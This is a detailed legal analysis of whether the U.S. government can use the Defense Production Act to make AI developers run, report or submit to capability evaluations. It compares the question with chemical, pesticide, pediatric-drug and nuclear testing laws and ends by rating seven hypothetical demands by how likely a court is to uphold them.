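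BIS could ask an AI developer for data on how people ordinarily use its model, such as how many requests the model refused in the past month, or require the developer to start keeping a record if it had none. Officials would learn something about safety from this data, including how often users asked for help with hacking and how often the model gave it. But somebody would have to run a test to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because most users are not trying to find out.

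The comparison with a meter, like the one with counting steel, therefore works best for a short public benchmark with fixed settings. Even then, the agencies behind the other surveys let companies estimate figures they lacked. If BIS did the same, a developer that had never run the benchmark could submit its engineers' estimate. To get a measured score, BIS would have to reject an honest estimate and order the developer to run the model.

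## How does Congress write a power to order tests?

When Congress wants companies to run tests, it usually grants a separate power to order them in addition to the power to require reports, and it settles practical questions such as who pays. Section 705 does neither, which supports a developer's argument that it doesn't cover evaluations. The government's best evidence comes from nuclear power, where regulators used a request for information to get reactor operators to do years of new analysis.

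### Tests and reports in the chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers, covers testing in section 4 and reporting in section 8.

Under section 4, printed in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, EPA must "require that testing be conducted" on a chemical if it makes three findings. The first is either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, or that companies make it in large quantities and a lot of it reaches people or the environment. The second is that too little information exists to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and the third is that testing is necessary to fill that gap.

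Congress widened this power in 2016. EPA can now "require the development of new information" for purposes such as reviewing a new chemical, provided it explains why it needs the information and how it used the information it already had. It can also order tests that another federal agency needs for its own regulatory work. Congress would have had less reason to allow this if agencies could generally get tests through their own reporting powers.

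The rest of section 4 deals with problems that arise in any testing program. EPA must specify the test methods and a deadline, taking into account the cost and whether enough laboratories and staff are available. It must normally start with simple screening tests. Companies that make the same chemical can choose one of them to do the testing, and a company that relies on another's results must pay a fair share of the cost.

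Section 8 lets EPA require manufacturers to keep "such records" and submit "such reports" as it may reasonably require, which is close to the wording of Section 705. But a company has to report only what it knows or can reasonably ascertain, according to the U.S. Code's *Reporting and retention of information*. For example, EPA can ask for reasonable estimates of future production and "all existing information" about a chemical's effects on health and the environment. Section 8 therefore covers existing and compiled information, while Section 4 covers new information. If a power to require reports included a power to order tests, EPA could use Section 8 to avoid all the conditions in Section 4.

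Congress later used section 8 to learn more about PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It told EPA to require every company that had manufactured them since 2011 to report for each year since then. But the information it required about health effects was limited to what already existed, so a company that had never tested its chemical would have no results to send.

A government lawyer could respond that section 8 shows Congress can limit a reporting power to existing information, and that Section 705 contains no such limit. The chemicals law therefore can't prove that Section 705 excludes testing. But the limits in section 8 also keep it separate from the testing power in section 4, and the Defense Production Act has no testing power that Congress needed to keep separate from Section 705.

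Another part of section 8 requires companies to tell EPA promptly when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. EPA explains in its guidance that companies don't have to search for such information. But they can't avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring it, because they are responsible for what a prudent person in their position would be expected to know. Under a similar rule, a developer could be in violation for refusing to read its own test logs, but it would be hard to argue that it knew the result of a test nobody had run.

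### Measuring air pollution

The Clean Air Act helps test the argument that running an evaluation is like reading a meter. Section 114, codified as *Recordkeeping, inspections, monitoring, and entry*, lets EPA require the owner of a pollution source to keep records, make reports, "install, use, and maintain" monitoring equipment, and "sample such emissions" using the methods, places and times that EPA chooses. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has close equivalents for records and reports, but none for monitoring or sampling.

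Sampling the smoke a factory already produces is less of an imposition than running an evaluation, because the factory can carry on as usual. Yet Congress listed sampling separately from reports, which makes it harder for the government to argue that a power to require reports includes even simple measurements.

The list ends with a power to demand "such other information" as EPA may reasonably require. The word "other" implies that Congress considered samples a kind of information, so a government lawyer could argue that the power to "obtain information" in Section 705 covers them. That argument would not settle whether a company has to produce them. A better argument is that Congress often lists overlapping powers to be safe. EPA might have been able to order some simple measurements even if Congress had mentioned only reports.

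### Calling in data on pesticides

A company must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it in the United States. If EPA later decides that it needs "additional data" to keep the registration in effect, it notifies every company that has registered the product. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* gives each company 90 days to show that it is "taking appropriate steps to secure" the data. EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does nothing.

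Congress did not use the word "test" in this provision, but it made clear in other ways that companies may have to produce new data. The provision lets companies share the cost of "developing" or "producing" the data and go to arbitration if they can't agree on the terms. These rules would make little sense if companies only had to send EPA data they already had. A developer therefore should not rely too heavily on the absence of the word "test" from Section 705.

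A pesticide company can also give up its registration and stop selling the product if the new studies would cost more than the product is worth. A developer would have no similar choice under Section 705.

### The rule on testing drugs in children

The court decision most relevant to a testing mandate is *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. FDA*, in which a federal district judge struck down a rule requiring drug companies to run studies in children. In *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*, Judge Kennedy (2002) began by describing the problem behind the rule. Companies often tested new drugs only in adults, because trials in children are expensive and ethically difficult. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a drug, doctors could prescribe it to children anyway, and they often just reduced the dose. But children's bodies can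 process drugs differently, so a smaller dose might do nothing or cause harm.

The FDA began in 1994 by telling companies to survey the data they already had and decide whether it supported instructions for use in children. If a company hadn't tested a drug enough, it had to state on the label that the drug's safety and effectiveness in children had not been established.

In 1997, Congress let drug companies earn six extra months of exclusive sales by running pediatric studies at the FDA's request. The FDA could not require these studies, and it expected many drugs to remain untested in children. In December 1998, it therefore issued the Pediatric Rule, which required companies to study new drugs in children unless they qualified for a waiver. The FDA could also make a company develop a version of the drug suitable for children. For drugs already on the market, the FDA first had to show that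 the studies were needed. If a company refused, the FDA could ask a court for an injunction or fines and, in rare cases, withdraw its approval of the drug.

Two advocacy groups and an association of doctors sued over the rule in December 2000, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FDA’s Pediatric Rule Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* (2000). In March 2002, the FDA told the court that it would suspend the rule for two years, but ten days later it said only that it might, as reported in KFF Health News' *FDA Criticized for Suggesting Suspension of Pediatric Clinical Trials Requirement*. After protests, it decided to keep the rule.

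### Why the FDA lost

Judge Kennedy struck down the rule in October 2002. The FDA had relied partly on its general power to make regulations for the "efficient enforcement" of the drug law. Kennedy replied that this power only helped the FDA carry out duties that Congress had given it elsewhere in the law.

The FDA had a better argument about labels. The law treats a label as misleading if it leaves out important facts about how people customarily use the drug. Doctors customarily gave many of these drugs to children, so the FDA argued that the labels should cover that use. Kennedy called the question "a close one", but he found it hard to see how a power over labels could let the FDA order new studies. He thought Congress would "likely have spoken more clearly" if it had intended that.

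The FDA also argued that a label could "suggest" using a drug in children even if it expressly warned that nobody had shown the drug to be safe for them. Kennedy rejected this too. The FDA's argument would have let it regulate any unapproved use of a drug that was common enough for the manufacturer to know about it.

The part closest to Section 705 is in a footnote. The FDA had cited its power to order companies to submit reports that it needed to decide whether to withdraw a drug's approval. Kennedy held that neither this power nor two others the FDA cited supported the rule "even arguably". This comes close to a ruling that a power to require reports does not include a power to order tests. But he gave no reasons, and the FDA's reporting power, unlike Section 705, was limited to data that a company had received or otherwise obtained.

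Finally, Kennedy found that the rule conflicted with Congress's choice. In January 2002, while the case was pending, Congress had renewed the incentive for voluntary studies. It had also created a fund, worth $200 million in the first year, for the FDA to pay others to do studies that companies declined. Two senators had proposed amendments similar to the rule and then withdrawn them. Kennedy concluded that the FDA could not replace a voluntary system with a compulsory one, even if the compulsory system was better policy.

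Supporters of the rule then had to persuade Congress. In the spring of 2002, members had introduced bills to write the rule into law, and one had passed the Senate health committee, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Federal Court Invalidates the FDA Pediatric Rule*. In December, the Bush administration announced that it would support legislation, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule*.

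The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires a company applying to sell a new drug, or an existing one for a new use, to submit data from studies suited to each relevant age group, unless the FDA waives or postpones the requirement. The FDA can also order studies of some drugs already on the market. The main duty is to "submit" data, which sounds like reporting, but Congress specified that the data must come from studies.

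### How far the pediatric case applies to Section 705

In some ways, BIS would be in a weaker position than the FDA was. Drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, but the FDA still couldn't order the studies. Kennedy also started from the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that rule.

Kennedy also gave weight to what the FDA had said about its own powers. In 1992, its commissioner, David Kessler, told pediatricians that if a company applied to sell a drug only for adults, "we're stuck". Kennedy found the remark illuminating, though it did not bind the FDA. A developer could similarly cite what BIS said in 2015 about the limits of its survey rules, although BIS was not talking about tests.

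The FDA argued that the drug companies themselves were not complaining about the rule. Kennedy replied that this missed the point, because the case was about the FDA's authority. Similarly, developers' cooperation with the 2024 survey does not establish that the government has the authority to compel them.

But much of Kennedy's decision rested on the conflict with Congress's voluntary program. Developers could use that reasoning only if Congress had set up a comparable program for AI evaluations. The FDA was also trying to derive a testing power mainly from rules about labels, whereas BIS would start from a broad power to obtain information. And a trial in children is much more burdensome than an automated benchmark. The decision helps developers mainly as an example of a court expecting clear words from Congress before letting an agency order tests. Other judges could decline to follow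 it because it came from a district court.

### What nuclear regulators asked for in 2012

After an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know whether American reactors could withstand worse earthquakes and floods than their designers had assumed. It used 10 CFR 50.54(f), which on its face covers only paperwork. The rule requires a reactor operator to submit written statements under oath when the NRC requests them to help decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the operator's license.

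In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent its *Request for Information* (2012) to the operators of 104 reactors. It asked each operator to use current methods to recalculate how strongly an earthquake might shake its site, and to compare the result with what the plant was designed to withstand. Operators in the central and eastern United States could use a new regional model of earthquake sources, but those in the West had to develop their own. If the new estimate was too high, the operator might have to spend another three or four years studying how the reactor would hold up. The NRC also asked operators to recalculate flood risks and to walk through their plants looking for weaknesses.

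The NRC expected all this to take an average of 13,300 hours per plant, about 40 times the yearly hours that BIS's 2024 proposal implied for each AI company. Much of that time was for analysis nobody had done before. A government lawyer could fairly say that the NRC was using a power to request information to get new information.

In a December 2011 spending law, Congress wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "shall require reactor licensees to re-evaluate" their earthquake, flood and other external hazards. The NRC later said it had issued the letters to comply with that law. So the letters could be seen as another case in which Congress expressly ordered the work it wanted.

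But the example still has some force, because the NRC had approved the requests in October 2011, two months before Congress acted. In 1991, it also asked operators to examine their plants for weaknesses to earthquakes, fires, floods and other external events, with no comparable instruction from Congress. The NRC evidently thought its existing powers were enough to make such requests.

### Why it matters that the operators had licenses

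In its 2012 letter, the NRC "requested" the new analyses but "required" only a written response, and an operator could propose a different method or a later date. An operator could in theory have complied by explaining why it would not do the analysis, but that would have meant telling the NRC, which could shut down its reactor, that it did not know whether the reactor was safe.

Section 705 differs mainly in that a developer does not need a license under the Defense Production Act to train or release a model, so BIS has none to suspend. A developer can truthfully tell BIS that it has no test result and do nothing more. If a reactor operator gives the same answer, the NRC can treat the missing analysis as a reason to restrict the license.

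The information requests were a milder option for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also had stronger powers. Its staff proposed three binding orders alongside the requests as part of the same response to Fukushima. BIS, by contrast, would be using Section 705 because it had no stronger power under the Act.

The nuclear example still gives the government some help, because an agency treated a request for information as covering a large amount of new analysis. Much of the earthquake work consisted of long calculations from geological data, using methods the NRC had chosen. That is closer to running a model on a set of test questions than anything in the older cases on company accounts. But the NRC was dealing with companies it licensed, and its request does not appear to have led to a court ruling on whether it could have forced an unwilling operator to do the work.

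### Whether other laws show what Section 705 means

Courts sometimes interpret one law by looking at how Congress has written others. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), people convicted of conspiring to launder money argued that prosecutors had to prove someone had taken a concrete step to carry out the plan. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Congress had expressly included that requirement in at least 22 other conspiracy laws.

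The Court reasoned similarly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding that a law letting the President "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorize tariffs. It noted that Congress had been explicit when it granted tariff powers elsewhere. Like that law, Section 705 gives the President broad powers in general terms. But tariffs are a form of tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the judges had a special reason to expect clear wording. The case for expecting it is weaker when the President orders a developer to run a test.

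The government could object that different Congresses wrote these laws for different purposes. The Congress that passed Section 705 in 1950 could not have meant it to contrast with a chemicals law from 1976. It was writing for a war and wanted a power that would work for any industry. Later Congresses were dealing with particular products, so they had more reason to go into detail. On this view, Section 705 lacks detail because of how Congress wrote wartime laws, and the omission is weak evidence that Congress meant to exclude tests.

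This objection has some force, but Congress was already writing testing requirements before 1950. Under the 1938 drug law, the government could block a company from selling a new drug if the company had not adequately tested its safety.

Congress also amended Section 705 in 2003, adding the sentence on industry studies when it renewed the Defense Production Act. President Bush signed the renewal sixteen days after he signed the Pediatric Research Equity Act on December 3. So the same Congress that required drug companies to submit data from new studies left Section 705 as a power to "obtain information". Few members are likely to have compared the two laws, but the government can't explain the difference by saying that they came from different eras.

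The practical details are better evidence than the dates. Whenever the government orders a test, of a pesticide or an AI model, someone has to choose the method, set a realistic deadline and pay for the work. Congress dealt with at least some of these questions in the chemicals, pesticide and pediatric drug laws, but with none of them in Section 705. The omission is weaker evidence when the test is a short automated benchmark, because Congress would hardly need to write rules on cost-sharing or laboratory capacity for such a small task.

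## Could the government test the models itself or use another part of the Act?

The government has a better argument for testing a model itself than for ordering the developer to test it, because Section 705 lets officials inspect a company's property. But officials would need the developer's help, and the Act does not clearly require the developer to give it. BIS could also order developers to keep records of future tests, but that would not require them to run any. The government could try to buy the tests with a rated order under Title I, but the Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order for a service it does not provide.

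### Whether running a model counts as inspecting it

The inspection power covers a company's "property" as well as its records and premises. That word is general enough to include a developer's model weights, which are among the most valuable things it owns, even though Congress presumably had paper and machinery in mind in 1950. A developer would struggle to argue in court that its weights are not property, because it would sue anyone who stole them.

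The weights are also electronic files. The Agriculture Department's inspection rule under the Act expressly covers "electronically-stored information" (*Audits and investigations*, Code of Federal Regulations). The Commerce Department's rule lacks those words but covers "information" in a company's possession or control (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations*, 2014).

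An inspector would learn almost nothing from reading a model's billions of numbers. Finding out whether the model can break into a network requires running it, and a developer could argue that this is experimenting, not inspecting. But inspectors often operate the things they inspect. House inspectors turn on the taps, and truck inspectors try the brakes. The law on workplace safety only lets inspectors "inspect and investigate", but Labor Department rules allow them to take environmental samples, as the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in a footnote in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

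In 1953, the Ninth Circuit held that officials could microfilm a car dealer's records. That decision would help the government more in defending its own tests than in defending a testing mandate, because officials would be doing the work themselves, just as they would in microfilming records. A developer could respond that a power to inspect doesn't necessarily include a power to test. The Clean Air Act gives officials separate powers to inspect monitoring equipment and to sample emissions, and the second would add little if inspecting always included sampling.

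The government's argument gets weaker as officials do more to the model. Asking it questions for a morning is much like testing a truck's brakes. But to learn what a determined attacker could do, testers may need to retrain a copy so that it stops refusing harmful requests, which is more like rebuilding the truck with a bigger engine.

### What help a developer would have to give

Even with a legal right to run a model, inspectors would need an account, computing time and probably someone to explain how the system works. Large models run on many specialized chips, using software that the developer's engineers wrote and outsiders may not understand.

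Under the Commerce Department's rule, a company must "permit" officials to inspect its property and interview its employees. A company that has to permit the inspection of a warehouse must presumably unlock the door, and giving officials a login to a model seems equivalent. Officials could use the interviews to ask engineers how to run the model. It is much less clear that the company would have to write software for them or lend them a thousand chips for a week.

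The department's chemical weapons rules are more specific. *Inspection of records* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies to provide equipment and, if necessary, "knowledgeable personnel" to help officials find, read and copy records. But those rules come under a different law, and even they do not require anyone to help with an experiment.

If officials wanted a special version of the model, the dispute might resemble the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. Rozenshtein makes this comparison when discussing a Title I order to retrain a model, and notes that the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act itself gives the government power to compel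 companies, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

Officials could avoid some of these problems by taking a copy of the weights and running it on government computers. Under the Commerce Department's rule, a subpoena may require "physical objects or property", but Section 705 expressly lets a court enforce a subpoena only by ordering testimony or documents. The government would have to either argue that the weights are documents or rely on the Act's general enforcement provision. A developer would probably fight this demand hardest, since anyone who stole the government's copy would have the model. The developer's right to send a certified copy instead of the original would not protect it, because a copy of the weights is as valuable as the original.

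Officials may not need Section 705 to test a model that is already on the market. In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a government inspector may observe without a warrant anything the public can observe. An official can likewise buy a subscription and ask the model questions. This approach doesn't work for unreleased models. Even for released ones, the public version usually has refusals and filters, and the developer may block an account that repeatedly tries to use the model for hacking.

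BIS would probably also need a new procedure, because the inspections in its current rule are meant to check that companies have followed the Act and the rules on rated orders. A developer that has never received a rated order has little for officials to check.

### When officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In September 1975, a workplace safety inspector asked to see the non-public area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The business had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. The inspector said he did not, so Barlow refused to let him in.

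The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three, holding that the safety law was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed inspections without a warrant or an equivalent. But the Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. The government can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how often it inspects each type of workplace, and does not have to show that the business has probably broken the law.

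*Barlow's* has an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that the government will supervise them closely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had put only four industries in this group in 45 years, and it refused to add hotels. AI developers would be very unlikely to qualify, since their industry is young and has no long history of government inspection.

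In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance's requirement that hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court objected that the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. It required only that owners who objected have the opportunity for a review, not that every demand be reviewed. Four justices dissented.

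Refusing an inspection under Section 705 can also be a crime, so a developer would need the same opportunity. The Commerce Department already has most of what it needs to provide one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compulsory process*, the department can apply for an inspection warrant if a company refuses access. It can do so without telling the company first, which both Supreme Court decisions allow.

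BIS could fairly easily write a neutral plan, such as inspecting, before release, every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Singling out one developer after a public quarrel with the administration would be harder to defend. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court required an opportunity for review partly to stop officials from using inspections as a pretext to harass businesses.

The Fourth Amendment would therefore slow an inspection but not prevent it. The developer would have a better argument that Section 705 lets officials look at a model but not run it. A judge would have to decide that question before issuing a warrant, because the judge is supposed to check that the law authorizes the inspection. The warrant would also have to show the developer the scope of the inspection, so BIS would need to specify which version it wanted to test and for what dangers, much as it would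 if it ordered the developer to run the tests.

### What an order to keep records could achieve

Developers would get little help from *Patel* in fighting an order to log their evaluations and save the results, because the hotels in that case did not challenge their duty to keep guest registers and the justices did not rule on it.

A good log would include the version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the full transcripts. Developers would then still have the separate scores, instead of reporting an average because they had thrown the rest away. A log would also make it harder for a developer that tested a model's hacking ability five times, under different conditions, to show BIS only the lowest score. Officials could give the saved transcripts to their own experts, who might notice something the developer had missed.

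A developer that runs no tests could keep an empty log. To prevent this, a government lawyer might try requiring records of each model's hacking ability, which a developer could not keep without measuring it. Workplace safety law is a weak precedent for this approach. It calls for rules requiring employers to keep accurate records of workers' exposure to toxic materials, but only for exposures that another section of the same law requires them to monitor or measure. The duty to measure comes from that other section, and the Defense Production Act has no equivalent.

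A logging order might even lead to less testing. Suppose an engineer suspects that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. If a test confirms this, the company has a permanent record that officials can demand and that lawyers might seek in a later lawsuit. The company can avoid creating that record by not running the test. In his *Patel* dissent, Justice Scalia explained that Los Angeles wanted hotel registers partly because criminals would avoid motels that recorded their identities. Developers could similarly avoid the tests most likely to produce damaging results.

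The definition of a test would matter too. Engineers often try things on a model informally, and a team that does this 200 times a week and spends ten minutes recording each attempt would lose about 33 hours a week. Software could record most of the details automatically. If BIS exempted informal tests to save time, a company could call an awkward test informal to avoid recording it.

Developers have strong reasons to keep testing anyway, because they need to know whether their products work and customers ask about safety. Section 705's confidentiality rule would also reduce the risk of recording a bad result. BIS could further weaken the incentive to avoid testing by making companies record each decision not to test for a listed danger, with the reasons. A developer could still choose not to test, but officials could read its reasons.

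### Buying an evaluation with a rated order

Under Title I, the government could offer to pay for an evaluation and make the developer put it ahead of other work. The government would first need a program that the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security secretary has approved for such support. Protecting critical infrastructure from hacking might qualify. An agency would then send the developer an order with a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. Under the 2014 rules, a company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO-rated order and 10 for a DX-rated one. In an emergency, it may have as little as six hours.

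An evaluation fits this system well in some ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an "item" that a buyer can order to include services and technical information, so both the testing and the written results could qualify. The buyer would have to specify what it wanted and pay for it, which would deal with two of the practical problems that Section 705 leaves open.

The main obstacle is that AI developers generally sell access to models, not evaluations of them. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for "a service not performed", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The government could argue that developers perform evaluations when they test their own models, but a company may also reject an order for something it provides only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. That describes most developers'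 internal testing. The system also relies on sellers' normal terms, and evaluations would have no regular price.

The Transportation Department's version of the rule is stricter. It lets companies reject only a service "not capable of being performed", according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A developer could not reject most evaluations on that ground, but the rule covers civil transportation.

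The Commerce Department could direct a developer to accept the order despite these exceptions. The dispute would then be about the Act itself. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the President require performance by "any person he finds to be capable" of it, which on its face covers a developer that has the model, computers and staff. According to Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that companies can be made to supply products they do not ordinarily make. But Baker thought Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. FEMA itself tells contractors that they must accept an order if they normally sell the material or service and can meet the delivery terms.

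A more promising plan is to order something the developer already sells. An agency could hire an outside testing firm under a rated order, and the firm would have to pass the rating on to its suppliers. If the firm needed access to a model that the developer sold to other customers, the developer would normally have to provide that access ahead of its ordinary business. The government would get its evaluation without ordering the developer to run one. But the firm would be testing the public version under the developer's usual terms of sale, which may forbid the hacking attempts that the testers want to make.

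The allocation power in Title I lets the President set "such conditions" as he considers necessary. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements. Those requirements could presumably include evaluations. LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. BIS's 2014 rules let it allocate goods only when rated orders would not secure enough supply or would severely disrupt the economy. BIS also needs the President to approve a finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before it can control the material's general distribution in the civilian market.

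### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 shows how uncertain the limits of Title I are. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth told officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24, he gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

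In an article written before the deadline, Rozenshtein argued that the answer depended on whether the government was demanding an existing product or a new one. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could say it wanted the same model on different terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell that product to anyone. Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk", though Rozenshtein thought the wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would look much more like a demand for a new product, so it would be harder to justify.

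An order to evaluate Claude would fall between those two demands. It would leave the model unchanged, so it would be less intrusive than retraining, but it would require work that Anthropic does not normally sell, not just different terms. A request for access to a version without refusals would also be hard to classify. A developer may already have such a version for its own tests, so it would not have to make anything new, but it could still say that the version was not for sale.

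The Pentagon does not appear to have carried out the threat. It instead used other laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the dispute did not lead to a ruling on Title I. Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest, because refusing can be a crime, and immediately ask a court to block the order. But a developer ordered to run a short benchmark might decide that running it was cheaper than suing, in which case there would again be no ruling.

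### Whether any part of the Act fits

In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government early access to new models. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law doubted that the government could make developers take part. They argued that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They read Title VII as a mixture of provisions meant to help administer the Act rather than grant sweeping powers. They thought officials normally used the information power to find weak points in supply chains, and that it would be hard to connect vetting a commercial model to a specific defense effort.

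Ball and Frazier are right that the fit is poor, but parts of their argument go too far. The 2003 amendment on industry studies removed the need to point to a specific defense effort. LawAI, writing about the 2023 reporting order, called the argument that the Act is about production and not restriction "legally dubious". Ball and Frazier also wrote that President Biden had used the Act to require model testing, but the 2023 order is better read as requiring only reports. They mentioned the power to inspect company property but did not consider whether a model might be property.

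Neither of the broader readings shows that the government could make a developer hand over an unreleased model. LawAI leaves open how a court would rule, and officials could use ordinary reports to do the tracking it describes under Section 705. Rozenshtein's remarks on the allocation power are about the terms on which a company sells a product. The inspection power is the closest match in the Act, but it fits a visit to the developer's offices better than a transfer of the model's weights.

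### Voluntary testing

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, currently evaluates models that the leading developers provide under voluntary agreements. Ball and Frazier proposed building on this with a testing period of two or three weeks before each release. If CAISI found that a model could threaten important computer systems, it would warn the federal cybersecurity agency, which could then help the likely targets prepare.

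The administration has since set up a voluntary program, following a June 2026 executive order in which President Trump asked companies to share previews of powerful models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). In early August, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of tests to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The official did not immediately explain exactly what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The statement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. By September, the White House had still not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,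 2026).

A cooperative developer can give testers things that the government would struggle to obtain under Section 705, such as an unreleased model, a version that doesn't refuse requests and help from engineers who know how to run it. Nobody has to apply for a warrant or decide whether a model is property. But a developer can refuse, offer only a weaker version or allow too little time for a thorough test without violating the Defense Production Act.

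Ball and Frazier expected developers to cooperate, partly to avoid blame if a model they had kept from government testers were then used in cyberattacks. They also thought cooperation was developers' best way to avoid compulsory testing. That second incentive is weaker if, as they argue, the President has no power to require testing, because it would then depend mostly on whether developers expected Congress to act.

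## Which demands for evaluations would probably survive a challenge?

A court would probably uphold a demand for test reports, tables, plans or estimates, but would probably reject a demand that a developer run a test. The least certain case is an order to rerun an automated test the developer already has, because rerunning it would take little work.

### Seven demands to one developer

Suppose a developer ran 40 evaluations on version 3 of its model before releasing it. It has since finished training version 4 but hasn't tested it. BIS then sends a survey under Section 705 with seven demands.

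| Demand | Information sought | Rough chance a court upholds it | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand over reports of the tests on version 3 | Existing | 95% | Trade secrets and legal privilege |
| 2. Tabulate those results by type of risk | Compiled | 95% | Tests that fit two categories |
| 3. List the tests planned for version 4 and those skipped | Existing and compiled | 90% | What counts as "skipped" |
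| 4. Estimate version 4's hacking ability from existing data | Compiled | 80% | Whether BIS is asking for an opinion |
| 5. Rerun an automated in-house hacking test on version 4 | New | 35% | Whether a rerun is more like counting stock or doing an experiment |
| 6. Run a test the government designed | New | 20% | How much work the test takes |
| 7. Commission a trial of how much version 4 helps novices with a hazardous task | New | Under 5% | Very little |

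The percentages are rough judgments, because no court has ruled on a demand for an AI evaluation. They apply only if the Act is still in force, BIS has any paperwork approval it needs, and questions about AI risks help to administer the Act. If a court agreed with Mehra that such questions don't, the developer would defeat all seven demands.

### Reports, tables and plans

Section 705 mentions records, so BIS could easily justify its demand for the old test reports. The developer's best objection is that they contain trade secrets, such as which attacks get past its safeguards. A hedge fund made a similar argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), claiming that having to report its investments to the Commission took its property without compensation. The court disagreed, because a trade secret keeps its value if the person who receives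 it has to protect it. The court declined to rule on publication, since the Commission had not yet decided to publish anything.

Section 705's confidentiality rule protects the developer from publication, and the developer probably couldn't challenge publication until the President decided to override the rule. The developer could withhold a lawyer's advice about a test under attorney-client privilege, but BIS could still request the score.

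Filling in the table of results is the same kind of work that manufacturers had to do in the Line of Business litigation. The developer could fairly complain that BIS's categories don't suit its tests. For instance, a test that requires a model to hack into laboratory equipment could belong under biology or cybersecurity. But the developer can pick one and explain why, so this is a poor reason to leave the table blank.

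The developer also knows which tests it plans to run, and it can say that the plan may change. A question about which tests it skipped is harder to answer, because the list of tests a company hasn't run is unlimited. BIS could fix this by listing the dangers it cares about and asking whether the developer has tested for each. If BIS also asks why a particular test wasn't run, and nobody at the company ever considered it, the developer can say so.

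### An estimate of the new model's ability

The developer could estimate version 4's hacking ability from its earlier models' results. Suppose version 2 solved 20% of a set of 40 hacking tasks and version 3 solved 35% of a different set of 40. If the score rises by the same amount again, version 4 should solve 50%.

That figure is very uncertain. With only 40 tasks in each set, chance could have moved either score by several points, and extending the line magnifies the error. The estimate is twice version 3's score minus version 2's, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.35 × 0.65/40 + 0.20 × 0.80/40), or about 16 percentage points. Even if the trend is a straight line, the 95% range runs from about 18% to 82%.

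The government would point out that BIS already asks drug companies to forecast their output and hiring. The developer would reply that an estimate with such a wide range is a guess, and that Judge Ryan refused in 1960 to let the FTC demand opinions. A court would probably side with the government, since the developer can report the estimate and its range without running the model. BIS might then find the answer useless and ask for a measurement instead.

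### Demands to run the model

The in-house hacking test is the evaluation that the government could best argue is a measurement. The developer has already chosen the tasks, tools and scoring method, so an engineer may only need to start a program and collect the results a few hours later. The government could argue that running the test is no more an experiment than counting the steel in a warehouse. The developer will probably run it before releasing version 4 anyway.

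The developer would answer that nobody knows the score until version 4 attempts the tasks, and that no verb in Section 705 covers making it attempt them. It could add that the government's theory would penalize careful companies, since only a developer that had already built a good test would have to run it whenever BIS asked.

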